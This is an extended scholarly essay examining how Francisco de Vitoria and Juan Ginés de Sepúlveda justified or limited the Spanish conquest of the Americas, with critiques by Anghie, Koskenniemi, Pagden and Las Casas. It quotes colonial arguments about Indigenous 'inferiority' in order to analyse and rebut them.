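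Vitoria warned that a lawful war could still be a mistake, since massacres and plunder might turn people against the faith, and that in that case the Spaniards had to find another method. Yet in the same passage he gave his plainest approval of what had been done, writing that he had "no doubt" the Spaniards had needed force to continue their work there, although he feared they had gone beyond what human and divine law allow.

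The title from the protection of converts is narrower. If a prince uses force or fear to drive converts back to idolatry, the Spaniards may make war to stop him and may at times depose him. Vitoria based this on friendship as well as religion, because the converts had become allies of the Christians.

He then accepted a title that does not depend on any wrong. Under it, if a large part of a people has become Christian, the pope may for a reasonable cause give them a Christian ruler and depose the unbelieving one, even if nobody has asked him to. The title holds even if Spaniards obtained the conversions by threats, as long as the converts really are Christians. Vitoria thought that under unbelieving rulers they might lapse or suffer persecution. He reasoned that the Church could free a Christian slave from an unbelieving master, and a Christian wife from an unbelieving husband who persecuted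 her, so it could free Christian subjects too.

This title is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the lecture. Vitoria had argued that unbelief does not take away rule, and that war only makes people pretend to believe. Yet under this title a prince loses public dominium because he is an unbeliever and his subjects are not, and a conqueror can benefit from baptisms he forced. Vitoria could answer that the pope acts for the converts, over whom he has spiritual authority. But the unconverted lose their ruler too, and by Vitoria's own account the pope has no authority over them. According to Gozzi (2019), in *The Rights of Peoples and Ius Gentium*, Vitoria recognised these peoples' rights and then ended by justifying the conquest through a papal mandate to spread Christianity. That description fits this title well, but it is too strong for the whole lecture, because the right to travel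 does not depend on the pope.

The title of alliance, by contrast, treats Indigenous states as full equals. Vitoria wrote that they sometimes fight just wars against one another, and that the side that has suffered a wrong may call in Spaniards and share the rewards of victory with them. He gave the example of the Tlaxcalans, who were said to have made such an agreement against the Mexicans, though *Defending Empire* points out that this was the story as the conqueror Hernán Cortés told it. Under this title, Tlaxcala can have a just cause, declare war and make a treaty. The Spaniards gain relatively little, because they may share in whatever Tlaxcala could lawfully take from the Mexicans but acquire no claim on Tlaxcala itself or on Peru.

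Vitoria noted with approval that the Romans had gained provinces this way, by defending their friends. The precedent is less reassuring than he thought. Pagden observes that Rome could use its duty to protect its clients to justify what were in effect wars of conquest, and Soto wrote that the Romans' right rested on force of arms.

The remaining titles Vitoria accepted are the rescue of innocent people from sacrifice or tyranny, and a people's free choice of the Spanish king as their ruler. Each raises its own difficulties.

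### Anghie's charge

Anghie first made his case against Vitoria in *Francisco de Vitoria and the Colonial Origins of International Law* (1996). The part about travel and trade can be set out as follows:

1. Because Indigenous peoples have reason, they can know the law of nations, and it binds them.
2. That law, as Vitoria describes it, entitles anyone to travel and trade anywhere.
3. It presents Spanish practices as universal ones, so peoples who live differently are bound to break it.
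4. Spaniards may make war on those who break it.
5. So Vitoria exposed these peoples to conquest by recognising their reason.

Anghie acknowledged that Vitoria had bravely championed Indigenous rights in his time, but he also called Vitoria's work "a particularly insidious justification of their conquest" because it was written in the language of equality (quoted in Koskenniemi's *Vitoria and Us*, 2014). China Miéville and Robert Williams have argued along similar lines. In Koskenniemi's summary of their view, the Salamanca theologians took back with the left hand what they had given with the right. *Vitoria's On the Indians, Legal Subjectivity and the Right to Travel* similarly argues that Vitoria made Christian Europeans full legal subjects with a right to travel the world, but made Native Americans only partial ones.

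Anghie's argument is weaker at its first step than at its second. A law that binds a people also protects it, and the law of nations required Spaniards to leave owners in peace. If Vitoria had denied that these peoples could reason, they would have fallen under the title of guardianship or been treated as natural slaves. Sharing a law with strangers exposes a people to conquest only if that law permits conquest in some circumstances. If the law of nations had let every people close its harbours, Anghie's conclusion would not follow, however much reason Vitoria had granted to the inhabitants.

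Anghie has a strong case about the content of Vitoria's law of nations. Vitoria's evidence for what all nations accept consists largely of Roman law, Scripture and Latin poets. The only Indigenous practice he cited was that these peoples let in other foreigners, and he used it as an argument against them.

### Objections from Vitoria's own side

Other theologians had seen the weakness long before. In 1546 Cano agreed that Spaniards might have rights as travellers or ambassadors, but said they had gone to America as conquerors, and that nobody would call Alexander the Great a traveller. He also thought it absurd that any law should forbid a prince to control foreigners' passage through his territory. According to Koskenniemi, Las Casas and the Jesuit Luis de Molina objected that no European nation would let in large numbers of armed foreigners.

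Soto attacked the claim to gold and pearls. Even if the inhabitants held such things in common, he argued, foreigners could not take them without the inhabitants' consent, just as the French could not enter Spain for that purpose without Spanish consent. Pagden points out that, on this argument, the Spaniards had in effect been mining illegally and owed restitution.

In *Defending Empire*, Pagden separates passage from trade. A right of passage only requires others not to hinder a harmless traveller, whereas a right to trade requires someone to deal with him. Pagden thinks trading is at most an imperfect obligation, a duty that nobody may enforce. An innkeeper who turns away a traveller at night behaves badly, but the traveller may not burn down the inn. The eighteenth-century Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel took this view of trade, and accused the Spaniards of using refusals to trade to disguise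 their greed. Samuel Pufendorf had already criticised the claim to hospitality in 1672, calling it crude to give everyone such a right regardless of how many came and why. He thought owners kept the final say over whether to share the use of their property.

These objections don't affect Vitoria's rule about kindness to strangers, but they defeat his fourth step, in which a refusal becomes a wrong serious enough to justify war. His own requirement that war be proportionate also counts against that step, since a merchant who loses a sale loses very little.

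Koskenniemi thinks that critics who focus on the American titles miss the main Spanish contribution to empire, which was a theory of private dominium. Under this theory, every human being may own, sell and exchange things, rulers may not interfere without good reason, and a prince may go to war over an injury to these rights. Merchants and bankers could then operate across the world with or without conquest, and Koskenniemi calls the result an "empire of private rights".

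Koskenniemi's reading makes sense of why, in Vitoria's rule on trade, the argument that protects an Indigenous man's private dominium from Spaniards also limits his prince's public dominium for the Spaniards' benefit. Because the man owns his gold, as Vitoria had insisted, he may sell it to a stranger, and his prince may not prevent the sale. Koskenniemi's thesis is about the later world economy, and supporting it would take evidence from much later than Salamanca. But it shows that a people could keep all its property and still lose control of its economy.

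### What his defenders say

Koskenniemi distinguishes two kinds of reply to Anghie. Georg Cavallar and Pablo Zapatero defend Vitoria on the merits. Zapatero credits him with a "big idea" that later generations turned into international law, and Cavallar calls his cosmopolitanism an impressive feat, though Cavallar is willing to blame Grotius and Vattel for helping European expansion. Ian Hunter objects to judging a sixteenth-century lecture by a universal standard of justice at all.

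Koskenniemi answers Hunter that historians always choose which context matters, and that European colonialism is as legitimate a context as the Salamanca of the 1530s. Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History*, adds that lawyers have to ask how ideas move through time, because the past can be a source of present obligations. Both points are fair, but whether the accepted titles undo Vitoria's earlier argument depends on what his premises permit, regardless of what he intended or who used his work later.

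Vitoria's intentions seem to have been decent. Mantilla (2021), in *Francisco de Vitoria's Normative Ideas and the Beginnings of International Law*, asks whether he made a genuine effort to weigh the interests of Indigenous nations along with Spain's, and points to his 1534 letter on Peru, in which he also condemned the massacre at Cajamarca. Grant (2019), in *Francisco de Vitoria and Alberico Gentili on the Juridical Status of Native American Polities*, argues that over the sixteenth century writers on the law of nations went from treating Indigenous rulers as the legal equals of European princes to calling them savages who could hold no dominium, and places Vitoria near the start of this decline.

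The best evidence for the defence comes from the end of the lecture. Vitoria imagined someone objecting that if these peoples had given no cause for war and did not want Spanish rulers, all travel and trade would have to stop. He replied that it would not, because the inhabitants had plenty of goods to barter and the Portuguese profited greatly from trade with similar peoples without subjecting them. So he did not think trade had to end in conquest. He also wrote that if the inhabitants let Spaniards trade in peace, the Spaniards had no more reason to seize their goods than to seize those of Christians. Valenzuela-Vermehren, in *Imperio, soberanía y justicia en el pensamiento internacionalista de Francisco de Vitoria*, accordingly reads the lecture as an account of order that limits the power of states and their recourse to war, rather than as a condemnation or a justification of empire.

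This defence works for peoples the Spaniards had not yet reached. It came too late for Mexico and Peru, because Vitoria thought the number of converts there already obliged the king to stay.

### Would the same rules hold in Spain?

Vitoria meant his rules to apply in Europe too. He wrote that the French could not lawfully stop Spaniards from travelling or living in France, "or vice versa". Pagden points out that this would have given the French as good a right to make war on Charles V as Charles had to make war in America. Castile's laws controlled the entry of foreigners, and Spain had expelled its Jews in 1492, but no theologian concluded that this entitled a neighbour to conquer it.

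In the French example, Vitoria condemned a Spanish ban on French traders if its purpose was to keep an advantage from the French and "not for the good of Spain", so a ban for the good of Spain would presumably have been lawful. By the same standard, a Mexican or Andean ruler could exclude Spaniards for the good of his country, and by 1539 any ruler who knew what had happened in Hispaniola had an excellent reason to do so. Vitoria never drew this conclusion, but his premises support it. Applied evenly, his right to trade would have justified very few of the wars that Spaniards had fought.

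Vitoria did not discuss Indigenous visitors to Spain, but his argument from the original freedom to travel applies to them too. By that argument, merchants from Cuba could have traded in Cádiz, and a child born to them while they lived there could have claimed citizenship. Nobody in Cuba had a fleet to enforce these rights, however, and a rule that anyone may enforce by war mostly benefits those with ships and guns. This part of Anghie's criticism holds even if the rule itself is fair.

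Vitoria was less even-handed about Christian rivals. He held that the pope could forbid other Christians to preach or trade in the Americas if this helped to spread the faith. He feared that the nations would quarrel, and he thought it just for the Spaniards alone to enjoy "the fruits of their discovery", since their monarchs had paid for the voyages. He thus used discovery to justify excluding other Christians, though he denied that it gave Spain any claim against the inhabitants. The pope could therefore exclude a French merchant whom no Indigenous prince could turn away, which is strange if trade is a right that no human law may remove without cause.

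The right to preach is the main test of whether these titles take back what Vitoria granted. The legal historian Arthur Nussbaum said that admitting non-Christian missionaries to Spain would have been unthinkable. Pagden agrees, but adds that Vitoria does not say so and, by the logic of his argument, could not. That may be too generous, because Vitoria claimed a right to teach the truth and to correct people who would otherwise miss salvation, and he would have denied that a Muslim preacher in Seville was doing either. The preacher would have said the same of him. Vitoria recognised this symmetry when he denied that merely announcing Christianity obliged anyone to believe it, but he did not apply it to the question of who may make war in order to be heard.

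The title under which a pope may replace an unbelieving ruler fails the test completely. Vitoria would hardly have agreed that a Muslim authority could depose a king of Spain because many people in Granada preferred Islam.

Of the five titles considered here, alliance applies equally to both sides, travel and trade would too if princes could refuse visitors for good reason, and those based on religion favour Christians from the start. All except the pope's power to appoint a Christian ruler required the Spaniards to show that somebody had done a wrong. Sepúlveda's argument for the wars began with what he took the inhabitants to be.

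## What did Sepúlveda say inferiority justified?

Sepúlveda wrote *Democrates secundus*, a dialogue defending the wars, about 1544. Leopold, a German "somewhat contaminated by Lutheran errors", raises doubts, and Democrates gives Sepúlveda's answers. In the English excerpts in Columbia College's *The New World*, Leopold recalls seeing Hernán Cortés pass through Prince Philip's palace. Cortés's exploits amazed him, but then he began to wonder whether Spaniards could justly make war on people "who had caused them no harm".

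Democrates accepts the usual rules of just war. A legitimate ruler must declare it for a just cause and with an upright purpose, and his soldiers must fight it properly. The main causes are repelling an attack, recovering stolen goods and punishing wrongdoers whose own cities have let them off. As Méndez Alonzo (2022), in *Civic Culture and Natural Serfdom of Native Americans*, points out, these rules did not fit a war on peoples who had never declared themselves enemies of Spain or of the Christian faith, so Sepúlveda looked for other causes. He gave four:

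1. These peoples are inferior by nature, and they refuse to obey their betters.
2. They commit crimes against nature, above all idolatry and cannibalism.
3. They sacrifice innocent people, whom the Spaniards may rescue.
4. Conquest opens the way for preachers.

Méndez Alonzo counts a fifth justification, keeping the conquered from returning to their old way of life. Only the argument from inferiority depends on what these peoples supposedly were, regardless of what they had done or what missionaries needed.

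### Why the wiser should rule

*De la justa causa de la guerra contra los indios*, a Spanish translation of the dialogue, includes Sepúlveda's own summary of this ground. Filled out from his longer discussion, the argument runs as follows:

1. By natural law the less perfect should obey the more perfect, as matter obeys form.
2. So people of greater prudence and talent are natural masters. Slower people are natural slaves, and obeying is good for them.
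3. The Spaniards far surpass the peoples of the Americas in prudence.
4. So those peoples ought to accept Spanish rule, which would bring them great benefits.
5. If they refuse, and no other way is possible, the Spaniards may impose it by war.

Sepúlveda quoted two authorities for the last step. One was the line in Proverbs that the fool shall serve the wise. The other was Aristotle's remark about making war on men who refuse to be governed, which Vitoria had passed over. Sepúlveda, who published a Latin translation of the *Politics* in 1548, was closer than Vitoria to what Aristotle meant.

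Sepúlveda's argument is better than John Mair's, which gave the right to rule to whoever arrived first, because Sepúlveda required the rulers to be wiser and their rule to benefit the ruled. He did not need the inhabitants to be mindless, and he conceded that their houses and trade showed they were not "totally lacking in reason". A father may send a crying child to school even though the child can reason. In the ninth of his written answers at Valladolid, which the *Controversia Las Casas-Sepúlveda* prints, Sepúlveda added that a delirious patient hates the doctor who treats him and a badly brought-up boy hates the teacher who punishes him, but both are better off for it. If a people's judgment really is that poor, its refusal of a government is weak evidence that the government would be bad for it.

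Sepúlveda's argument goes wrong when it moves from refusal to war. The boy's father chose the teacher, and the patient's family sent for the doctor, but nobody in Mexico had asked the Spaniards to come. Vitoria held that only a wrong can justify war, and refusing to obey someone is a wrong only if he already has a right to command. Sepúlveda therefore had to assume that greater prudence gives a right to rule, which is what he was trying to prove. Even if the less perfect ought to follow the more perfect, a foreign king might have no right to force them to.

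Sepúlveda wrote that the peoples of the Americas were as inferior to Spaniards "as children to adults, or women to men", and that he might even say as apes to men. The comparison to children suggests that Spanish rule would end, since children grow up. But women in Sepúlveda's world remained under men's authority whatever they learned, and his plans for the Americas look more like a husband's authority than a guardian's. According to Fernández-Santamaria's *Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda on the Nature of the American Indians* (1975), he foresaw "freer and more liberal treatment" once the inhabitants had mended their ways and become Christians. Even then, he held, they should not have the same rights as the king's other Christian subjects, because he thought it unjust to give equal rights to unequal people.

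His evidence for Spanish superiority was mostly a list of famous names, including the Roman poet Lucan, the two Senecas, St Isidore, and the Muslim philosophers Averroes and Avempace. He also praised the Spaniards' courage, frugality and mercy in victory. Castilla Urbano (2010), in *Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda's Democrates secundus, rhetoric or ideology?*, traces these standards to the civic humanism that Sepúlveda had absorbed in Italy, which took ancient Rome as its model of virtue, glory and culture. But settlers and soldiers would exercise Spanish rule from day to day, and Sepúlveda himself later described some of them as criminals whom Spain had banished.

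### Two kinds of slavery

Leopold asks who could be born under such an unlucky star that nature condemned him to servitude. He says jurists teach that all human beings were originally free and that slavery came later, against nature. Democrates replies that jurists and philosophers mean different things by slavery. Jurists mean a condition imposed from outside, "born of superior strength and from the laws of peoples", while philosophers mean a slow mind and barbarous customs.

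Vitoria had separated the two in much the same way, so both men agreed that a weak mind does not make anyone another person's legal property. But Sepúlveda thought greater wisdom gave people a right to make others obey. Vitoria thought it only made them fit to guide others, though he left open whether a weak mind could justify guardianship.

Scholars dispute how far Sepúlveda kept to this distinction. Columbia College's introduction includes the right to enslave among the issues he and Las Casas debated, and the historian Lewis Hanke maintained that Sepúlveda used the Latin word *servus* to mean "slave". Fernández-Santamaria suspects that Hanke's reading comes from Las Casas, and contrasts it with Robert Quirk's view that Sepúlveda meant "serf". Fernández-Santamaria also finds that Sepúlveda described the inhabitants as clients and tributaries, the terms for peoples under Roman power. Aristotle's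 master rules mainly for his own sake, but Sepúlveda wanted the Spaniards to rule peaceful Indigenous people for the benefit of those people.

Valencia Constantino (2020), in *La "defensa" aristotélica de la esclavitud de los indios americanos*, goes further and argues that Sepúlveda defended *imperium* (the authority to govern), not *dominium* in the narrow sense of Roman private law (the ownership of a thing, such as a slave). Valencia Constantino blames part of the misunderstanding on Marcelino Menéndez Pelayo, who translated *apud Indos* ("among the Indians") in the dialogue's title as "against the Indians".

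The distinction between governing people and owning them is fair, and it clears Sepúlveda of claiming that inferior people are merchandise. But Vitoria had also used dominium for political authority, and Sepúlveda was attacking dominium in that wider sense. Quirk's "serf" is also a weaker defence than it sounds, since a serf too must work for a lord he did not choose. Democrates himself says that the Mexicans could easily exchange their rulers for Christian ones and live under "a servitude a little less harsh".

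### Did the inferior still own their goods?

Sepúlveda argued that Indigenous Americans' alleged inferiority justified Spanish rule over them. In his view, they kept their property if they accepted that rule, but they could lose it by going to war to resist.

In the dialogue, Leopold asks about a ruler who attacks his neighbours for their fields because his own state is cramped or poor. Democrates replies, "That would not be war but theft." This shows only that need is no excuse, since Leopold does not describe the neighbours as inferior. A later exchange is more telling. Leopold argues that Spaniards who waged a cruel war for gold must give back what they took, just as highwaymen must. If inferior people could own nothing, Democrates could have answered that the Spaniards had nothing to give back. Instead he says that approving of a prince's rule does not mean approving of all his officials'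 sins, and he doubts that everyone fought in that way.

Sepúlveda was more explicit in a letter to Francisco de Argote, which Castilla Urbano (2012), in *La consideración del indio en los escritos sepulvedianos posteriores a la Junta*, dates to May 1552. He wrote that it was unlawful to plunder or enslave these peoples, and that the Spaniards should respect their goods and rule them as a king rules his subjects, for the subjects' benefit, not as an owner commands his slaves. Sepúlveda was defending his reputation by then, so he had a reason to sound mild. But he said much the same in his later history of the New World, which he never published. There he wrote that the monarchs had wanted the inhabitants to be subjects who kept their liberty and property, like the common people of Spain.

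The Valladolid papers fit this reading. Las Casas argued that Alexander VI's grant gave Castile supreme jurisdiction and a reasonable tribute, but no claim to private property. In his twelfth answer, Sepúlveda insisted that conquest had to come before preaching, but he did not dispute the point about property. He also read Paul III's 1537 bull as a rebuke to soldiers who had enslaved and abused people without the king's authority.

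In a just war, however, the victor could take goods and captives. Sepúlveda held that a people's alleged inferiority gave the Spaniards a right to rule it, and he counted refusal of that rule as a just cause for war. A people that resisted could therefore lose its land. The Requirement had offered much the same terms.

Even those who submitted were not very secure. Sepúlveda claimed that nobody in Mexico owned a house or field that he could leave to his heirs, because everything belonged to the rulers. He meant this as proof that the Mexicans were servile, and he did not conclude that Spaniards could take their land. But if the claim had been true, a Spaniard who replaced the ruler could have taken all the land without robbing any private owner. According to Castilla Urbano, Sepúlveda also defended encomiendas in the dialogue as a just reward for conquerors. The labor demanded under an encomienda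 could leave a family without time to farm a field it had kept.

Sepúlveda openly acknowledged the profit motive. In the twelfth answer he wrote that if the Crown gave up conquest, it would find nobody to protect the preachers, even at thirty ducats a month. Men went at their own expense, he said, because they hoped to gain from the gold and silver mines and from the inhabitants' help once they had subjected them. He was probably right about recruitment, but this is hard to reconcile with his promise that the Spaniards would rule for the good of the ruled, because men who had paid their own way would expect to get their money back.

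### The prince of Tunis

Leopold objects that if the wise should rule the less wise, many kings should not be on their thrones. He uses a Muslim kingdom as his example because, he says, he would rather look for examples of misfortune among unbelievers than among his own people. Suppose the crown of Tunis passes by inheritance to an eldest son who is less prudent and virtuous than his younger brothers. Leopold asks whether, on Democrates' doctrine, it shouldn't go to the best of them.

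Democrates admits that reason and the natural order would always put the wisest in charge, but he would not depose the prince. He compares the kingdom to a body in which bad humours, fluids then thought to govern health, have come to dominate. A doctor normally purges them, but holds back if the purge could throw the whole body into a worse upheaval, because he would rather "that the man live, even though in bad health".

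Democrates could have replied that the kingdom belonged to the prince because he had inherited it. But that reply would have threatened Sepúlveda's argument for conquest. If lawful inheritance outweighs greater wisdom in Tunis, lawful election should outweigh it in Mexico, where by Sepúlveda's own account the people chose their kings. So Sepúlveda gave the prince no right that could hold against a wiser rival, and opposed removing him only because it would do too much damage.

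That protection ought to cover Indigenous rulers even more clearly, because conquest is a more drastic intervention. Replacing one brother with another would change the ruler of Tunis but leave its laws and religion alone. Conquering Mexico took a war and put foreigners in charge of a whole society.

Sepúlveda could reply that the prince is only somewhat less wise than his brothers, whereas the peoples of the Americas are like children compared with the Spaniards, and a sicker patient justifies a riskier cure. This is a reasonable reply if the gap is that wide. But he would then be giving up the general rule that the more prudent may impose their government by arms, and his case would depend on measuring the gap. He would also have no justification for conquering a people only moderately less wise than Spain.

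Sepúlveda could also reply that the conquest did more good than harm. He believed this, and argued in his eleventh answer that the war had prevented more deaths than it caused and would save the souls of converts. But those benefits belong to his arguments from sacrifice and preaching, and a people that sacrificed nobody could be just as "inferior". Las Casas pressed him on the harm. In the translation by Glanville and colleagues, he asks how many people exactly Sepúlveda would have the soldiers kill, rob or drive into the mountains, and "where exactly he would draw the line".

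Still, the Tunis reply would give Indigenous rulers little security. It protects them only while removing them would do more harm than good, so it would not rule out a quick conquest without bloodshed. Vitoria distinguishes a capacity from a title, so on his view the prince keeps his throne even if his brother could replace him without harm.

The case also shows that Sepúlveda applied the rule unevenly. Castilla Urbano reports that he taught that peoples must put up with bad kings, because God sends them as a punishment for sin. Sepúlveda could reply that this forbids subjects to rebel but doesn't limit what outsiders may do. But then a wiser foreign prince could lawfully depose a foolish king of Spain, provided it could be done smoothly, and Sepúlveda, as the emperor's chronicler, can hardly have wanted that.

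### How the argument changed

In their *Introduction* to Sepúlveda's writings on the conquest, Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) explain that he modified his arguments in response to Las Casas and to the Dominican theologians who were working to keep his dialogue *Democrates secundus* out of print. They follow his case through that dialogue, the *Apologia* of 1550, the record of Valladolid that Las Casas printed in 1552, and the angry reply that Sepúlveda wrote to it in 1553–54.

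In the *Apologia*, written to defend the dialogue, Sepúlveda cited Aquinas to describe barbarians as people "wanting in reason", who must obey the more civilised to gain better customs and institutions. Castilla Urbano notes that he discreetly said nothing there about rewarding conquerors with encomiendas. At Valladolid he gave the inhabitants' crimes as his first justification and their inferiority as his second. When Las Casas objected that people with cities and political order are not barbarians, Sepúlveda replied in his eighth answer that barbarians are people who do not live by natural reason and who publicly approve of bad customs. He added that this might come from a lack of religion, or from bad habits and a lack of good teaching and punishment. He now allowed, as the Salamanca theologians had, that upbringing could explain barbarism, and he avoided directly citing Aristotle's natural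 slavery.

He also softened his view of what war was for. In a passage Méndez Alonzo quotes, he had written that Christians could, in some circumstances, justly destroy a people whose laws tolerated the worst crimes. In his first answer at Valladolid, he said the aim was to subject the inhabitants and end their idolatry, not to kill or destroy them.

Sepúlveda's most surprising remark comes in the twelfth answer. Las Casas wanted the inhabitants to come under the Crown only after they had become Christians. Sepúlveda replied that it would make more sense for the Spaniards to hold them in subjection until they converted and then leave them in the "liberty and lordship" they had before. He was objecting to Las Casas's timetable, not proposing a policy, and he added at once that they deserved to lose both liberty and lordship for their sins and idolatry. But lordship is public dominium, so he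 was admitting that they had once held it, which they could not have done if being slow-witted had made them unfit to rule.

In his reply of 1553–54, Sepúlveda claimed that the judges had come to agree with him in the second session. He said that they all accepted war against idolaters and others who broke natural law, and that most of the jurists accepted several or all of his four grounds for war. Historians have not found the judges' written opinions, so this claim depends on his word. In 1573, he told Philip II that most of Spain's learned men had mistakenly called the conquest unjust. Even by his own account, the ground that all the judges accepted concerned the inhabitants' conduct rather than their alleged inferiority.

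Sepúlveda revised the theory of natural masters again in *De regno*, his 1571 treatise on monarchy. He now placed many people in a middle group, neither natural masters nor natural slaves. He also distinguished two ways of ruling barbarians. He thought the peoples of the Americas should be ruled as a king rules free subjects, for their own good. He reserved despotic rule, which serves the master's profit, for peoples he thought naturally criminal or content to be slaves, and he included many of the Africans whom the Portuguese captured. Like Vitoria in his letter of 1546, he suggested that such captives lived better than they had at home, though he left the final judgment to wiser men.

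Castilla Urbano thinks that these grades of barbarism echo Las Casas, who had distinguished several kinds of barbarian at Valladolid. That is plausible, because in the dialogue Sepúlveda had lumped the more and less civilised peoples of the Americas together. But in 1571 he still held his main conclusion, that a civilised nation could use force against barbarians who refused its government.

### The people he would have left in peace

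Sepúlveda accepted that unbelief alone gives no just reason to attack anyone. Democrates says that if the New World contained a civilised and humane people who worshipped the true God according to the law of nature, war against them "would seem" unlawful, even if they had never heard of the Gospels. When Leopold doubts that many peoples anywhere keep natural law, Democrates tells him to judge a nation by its public customs and institutions, not by the sins of individuals.

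The concession conflicts with the argument from inferiority. A people might meet all these conditions but be somewhat less prudent than the Spaniards. Under the rule about natural masters, the Spaniards could conquer them if they refused to obey, but under the concession the Spaniards had to leave them alone. The best way to reconcile the two is to take inferiority to mean a failure to keep natural law, whatever a people's intelligence. Fernández-Santamaria reads Sepúlveda roughly this way, concluding that Sepúlveda would accept any people's laws and institutions if they agreed with natural law.

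Castilla Urbano observes that Sepúlveda's first two grounds for war, barbarism and crimes against nature, reinforce each other, because he uses the crimes as proof of the barbarism. If inferiority just means approving of such crimes, his position is more consistent but less distinctive, because inferiority is no longer a separate reason for war. He would need to explain what gives Spain jurisdiction over other nations' crimes, and their people's alleged slowness of mind would not help him do that.

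The standard was also hard for his own side to meet. Sepúlveda held idolatry to be a just cause of war, but ancient Rome, the empire he took as his model for Spain, worshipped idols and so would itself have been a lawful target. He also could not treat everything the settlers did as private sin, because forced labour was a public institution in the Spanish colonies.

Sepúlveda never had to apply the exemption, because he denied that any people in the Americas qualified for it. The hardest case was Mexico, because he acknowledged that people considered its inhabitants the most civilised of all.

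## Were Indigenous peoples inferior in fact, and does the argument need the answer?

Sepúlveda called the Mexicans natural slaves although he knew that they had cities, markets and elected kings. About five years earlier, Vitoria had taken similar institutions as proof that the peoples of the Americas could reason. He found "a certain method in their affairs". They had orderly polities, definite forms of marriage, magistrates, overlords, laws, workshops and a system of exchange, all of which he thought required the use of reason. He also said that they had a kind of religion and made no mistakes about things that are self-evident to other people.

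Vitoria's list is good evidence that these peoples were not mad or witless, since people who cannot reason do not run courts or markets. It is weaker evidence that they were not natural slaves in Aristotle's sense. Castilla Urbano thinks the list made it hard to go on calling them that, because Aristotle himself recognised civilised peoples by these qualities. But if Heath is right about the *Politics*, Aristotle's barbarians also had cities and laws, and what they lacked, in his view, was good judgment about how to live. Vitoria also credited the peoples of the Americas with the use of reason only "according to their kind", which leaves open how well they reasoned.

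Vitoria compared Indigenous peoples with Spanish peasants, whose poor upbringing also made them seem stupid. If reports of dullness proved that the peoples of Mexico and Peru were irrational, they would have proved the same of much of rural Castile. Nobody believed that, so the reports proved little.

### Two descriptions in one lecture

Vitoria described the same peoples again at the end of the lecture, when he set out the doubtful title of guardianship, and this description conflicts with his earlier one.

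| | When he defended their dominium | When he discussed guardianship |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Orderly polities with magistrates and overlords | No proper magistrates; unfit to found or run a lawful state |
| Law | Laws | No proper laws |
| Household | Definite forms of marriage | Unable to manage family affairs |
| Crafts | Workshops | No artisans; neither liberal nor mechanical arts |
| Livelihood | A system of exchange | No careful farming; food hardly better than that of beasts |

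Part of the clash comes from a change of standard. A people can have laws and magistrates that a Spanish theologian thinks unfit for a well-run state, and in the harsher passage Vitoria was measuring them against "the standard required by human and civil claims". But a change of standard can't explain how a people could have workshops and no artisans.

Vitoria relied on travellers' reports for the charge of dullness, so he may have been passing on other men's opinions. But the harsher description is in his own words, and he ended it by saying that all these peoples were of the type Aristotle called natural slaves. Castilla Urbano remarks that Vitoria appears to enjoy listing their shortcomings and was as perplexed by their way of life as the keenest believers in natural slavery.

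Vitoria may also have conflated reports of different peoples. He never crossed the Atlantic. Castilla Urbano thinks he must have known Cortés's second letter, which had circulated in Spain since 1522, or a very similar text, and so would have read about Mexico. Missionaries from his own convent also went to the Caribbean, where communities were smaller. Each description might have been roughly true of some peoples, but Vitoria applied both to all of them. This explanation is a guess, since he doesn't say where either description came from.

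Vitoria's rule about peaceable possession put the burden of proof on the Spaniards, and two accounts that contradict each other do not meet it. Even the harsher account describes these peoples as "not wholly unintelligent", which was enough for his defence of their ownership. Which account was true matters mainly for guardianship.

### Mexican cities as proof of servility

Sepúlveda had heard people praise the Mexicans for their institutions, and he rejected that praise in the excerpts that Columbia College prints. He said that natural need drives any people to have houses and trade, so these prove only that the Mexicans were not bears or monkeys. Skilled craftwork, he argued, proves no more, because birds and spiders make things that no human being can properly imitate. He added that the Mexicans had no written laws and only vague memories of their past, which they recorded in paintings.

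Sepúlveda thought the Mexicans' elected kings were the most damning evidence against them. Because the throne was not inherited, he argued, they could have used any king's death to obtain a freer state, but each time they chose another master. They worked the king's land and the land that paid for public feasts and sacrifices, kept a third for themselves, and paid heavy taxes as well. They did all this willingly, with no army forcing them, which he called "a definite sign" of a servile soul.

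Sepúlveda's argument from elections would apply equally to the Germans. Their princes had elected his own employer, Charles V, as emperor in 1519, when they could have chosen to have no emperor, and nobody concluded that Germans were born slaves. Castilians had no such choice, since their crown was hereditary. But a Castilian peasant who owed rent to a lord, a tithe to the Church and taxes to the king might also have found the Mexican arrangement familiar.

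It is hard to see how the Mexicans could have shown Sepúlveda that they were capable of ruling themselves. He called them servile because they obeyed their kings willingly, but if the kings had ruled by force, he could have called the kings tyrants. He also described the Mexicans as ferocious when they fought one another and as cowards when they met Spaniards. He made an exemption for a civilised people that worshipped the true God, but it depended on religion and morals, so the Mexicans could not have qualified by having roads, courts or markets.

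Sepúlveda never said what would count as evidence of intelligence, although he could have checked some of his claims, such as that no Mexican had a house or field to leave to his heirs. His comparison with spiders can also be tested, since a spider makes only the web its kind makes and cannot learn another craft. Las Casas wrote in his eighth reply that wherever missionaries had taught Indigenous pupils, they had made remarkable progress in reading, writing, singing, musical instruments, grammar and logic. If that was true, the comparison fails. By then Sepúlveda had allowed that barbarism might come from bad habits and a lack of teaching. That is consistent with the pupils' progress, but it gives up the claim that these peoples were inferior by birth.

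### Whose reports to believe

Gomes (2024), in *Tomás de Aquino e os Bárbaros na Apologia de Las Casas*, follows Las Casas's summary of Sepúlveda's case. According to that summary, Sepúlveda relied on people who had lived in the Americas and had sworn that the inhabitants were ignorant and could learn only mechanical skills. He also relied on Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, whose history of the Indies the Council of the Indies had approved.

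Las Casas replied that Oviedo was not a fit witness against these peoples because he was their capital enemy and, by his own admission, one of their plunderers. He added that Oviedo's book held almost as many lies as pages. Glanville and colleagues note that in the passages Las Casas cited, Oviedo mentions that he had served as an official assayer of gold and had inspected and weighed some impressive nuggets. That is not a confession of robbery, though it does show that his post depended on the mines.

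Las Casas thought that Sepúlveda should have consulted the friars who had spent years among Indigenous peoples. The friars were better placed to judge than Sepúlveda, who had never left Europe, but they also had a stake in the answer, because their mission would have been hopeless if these peoples could learn nothing. Las Casas had spent decades in the Americas, which made him the best informed of the three men and also the most committed.

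In *Apologetic History of the Indies*, Las Casas wrote that many Spaniards arrived after the conquest had destroyed the inhabitants' governments and killed most of the people. They found confusion and misery, and assumed that things had always been that way. A traveller who reached Castile after a plague and a civil war might have made the same mistake. This gives reason to doubt many sincere reports, possibly including those that Vitoria repeated when he discussed guardianship.

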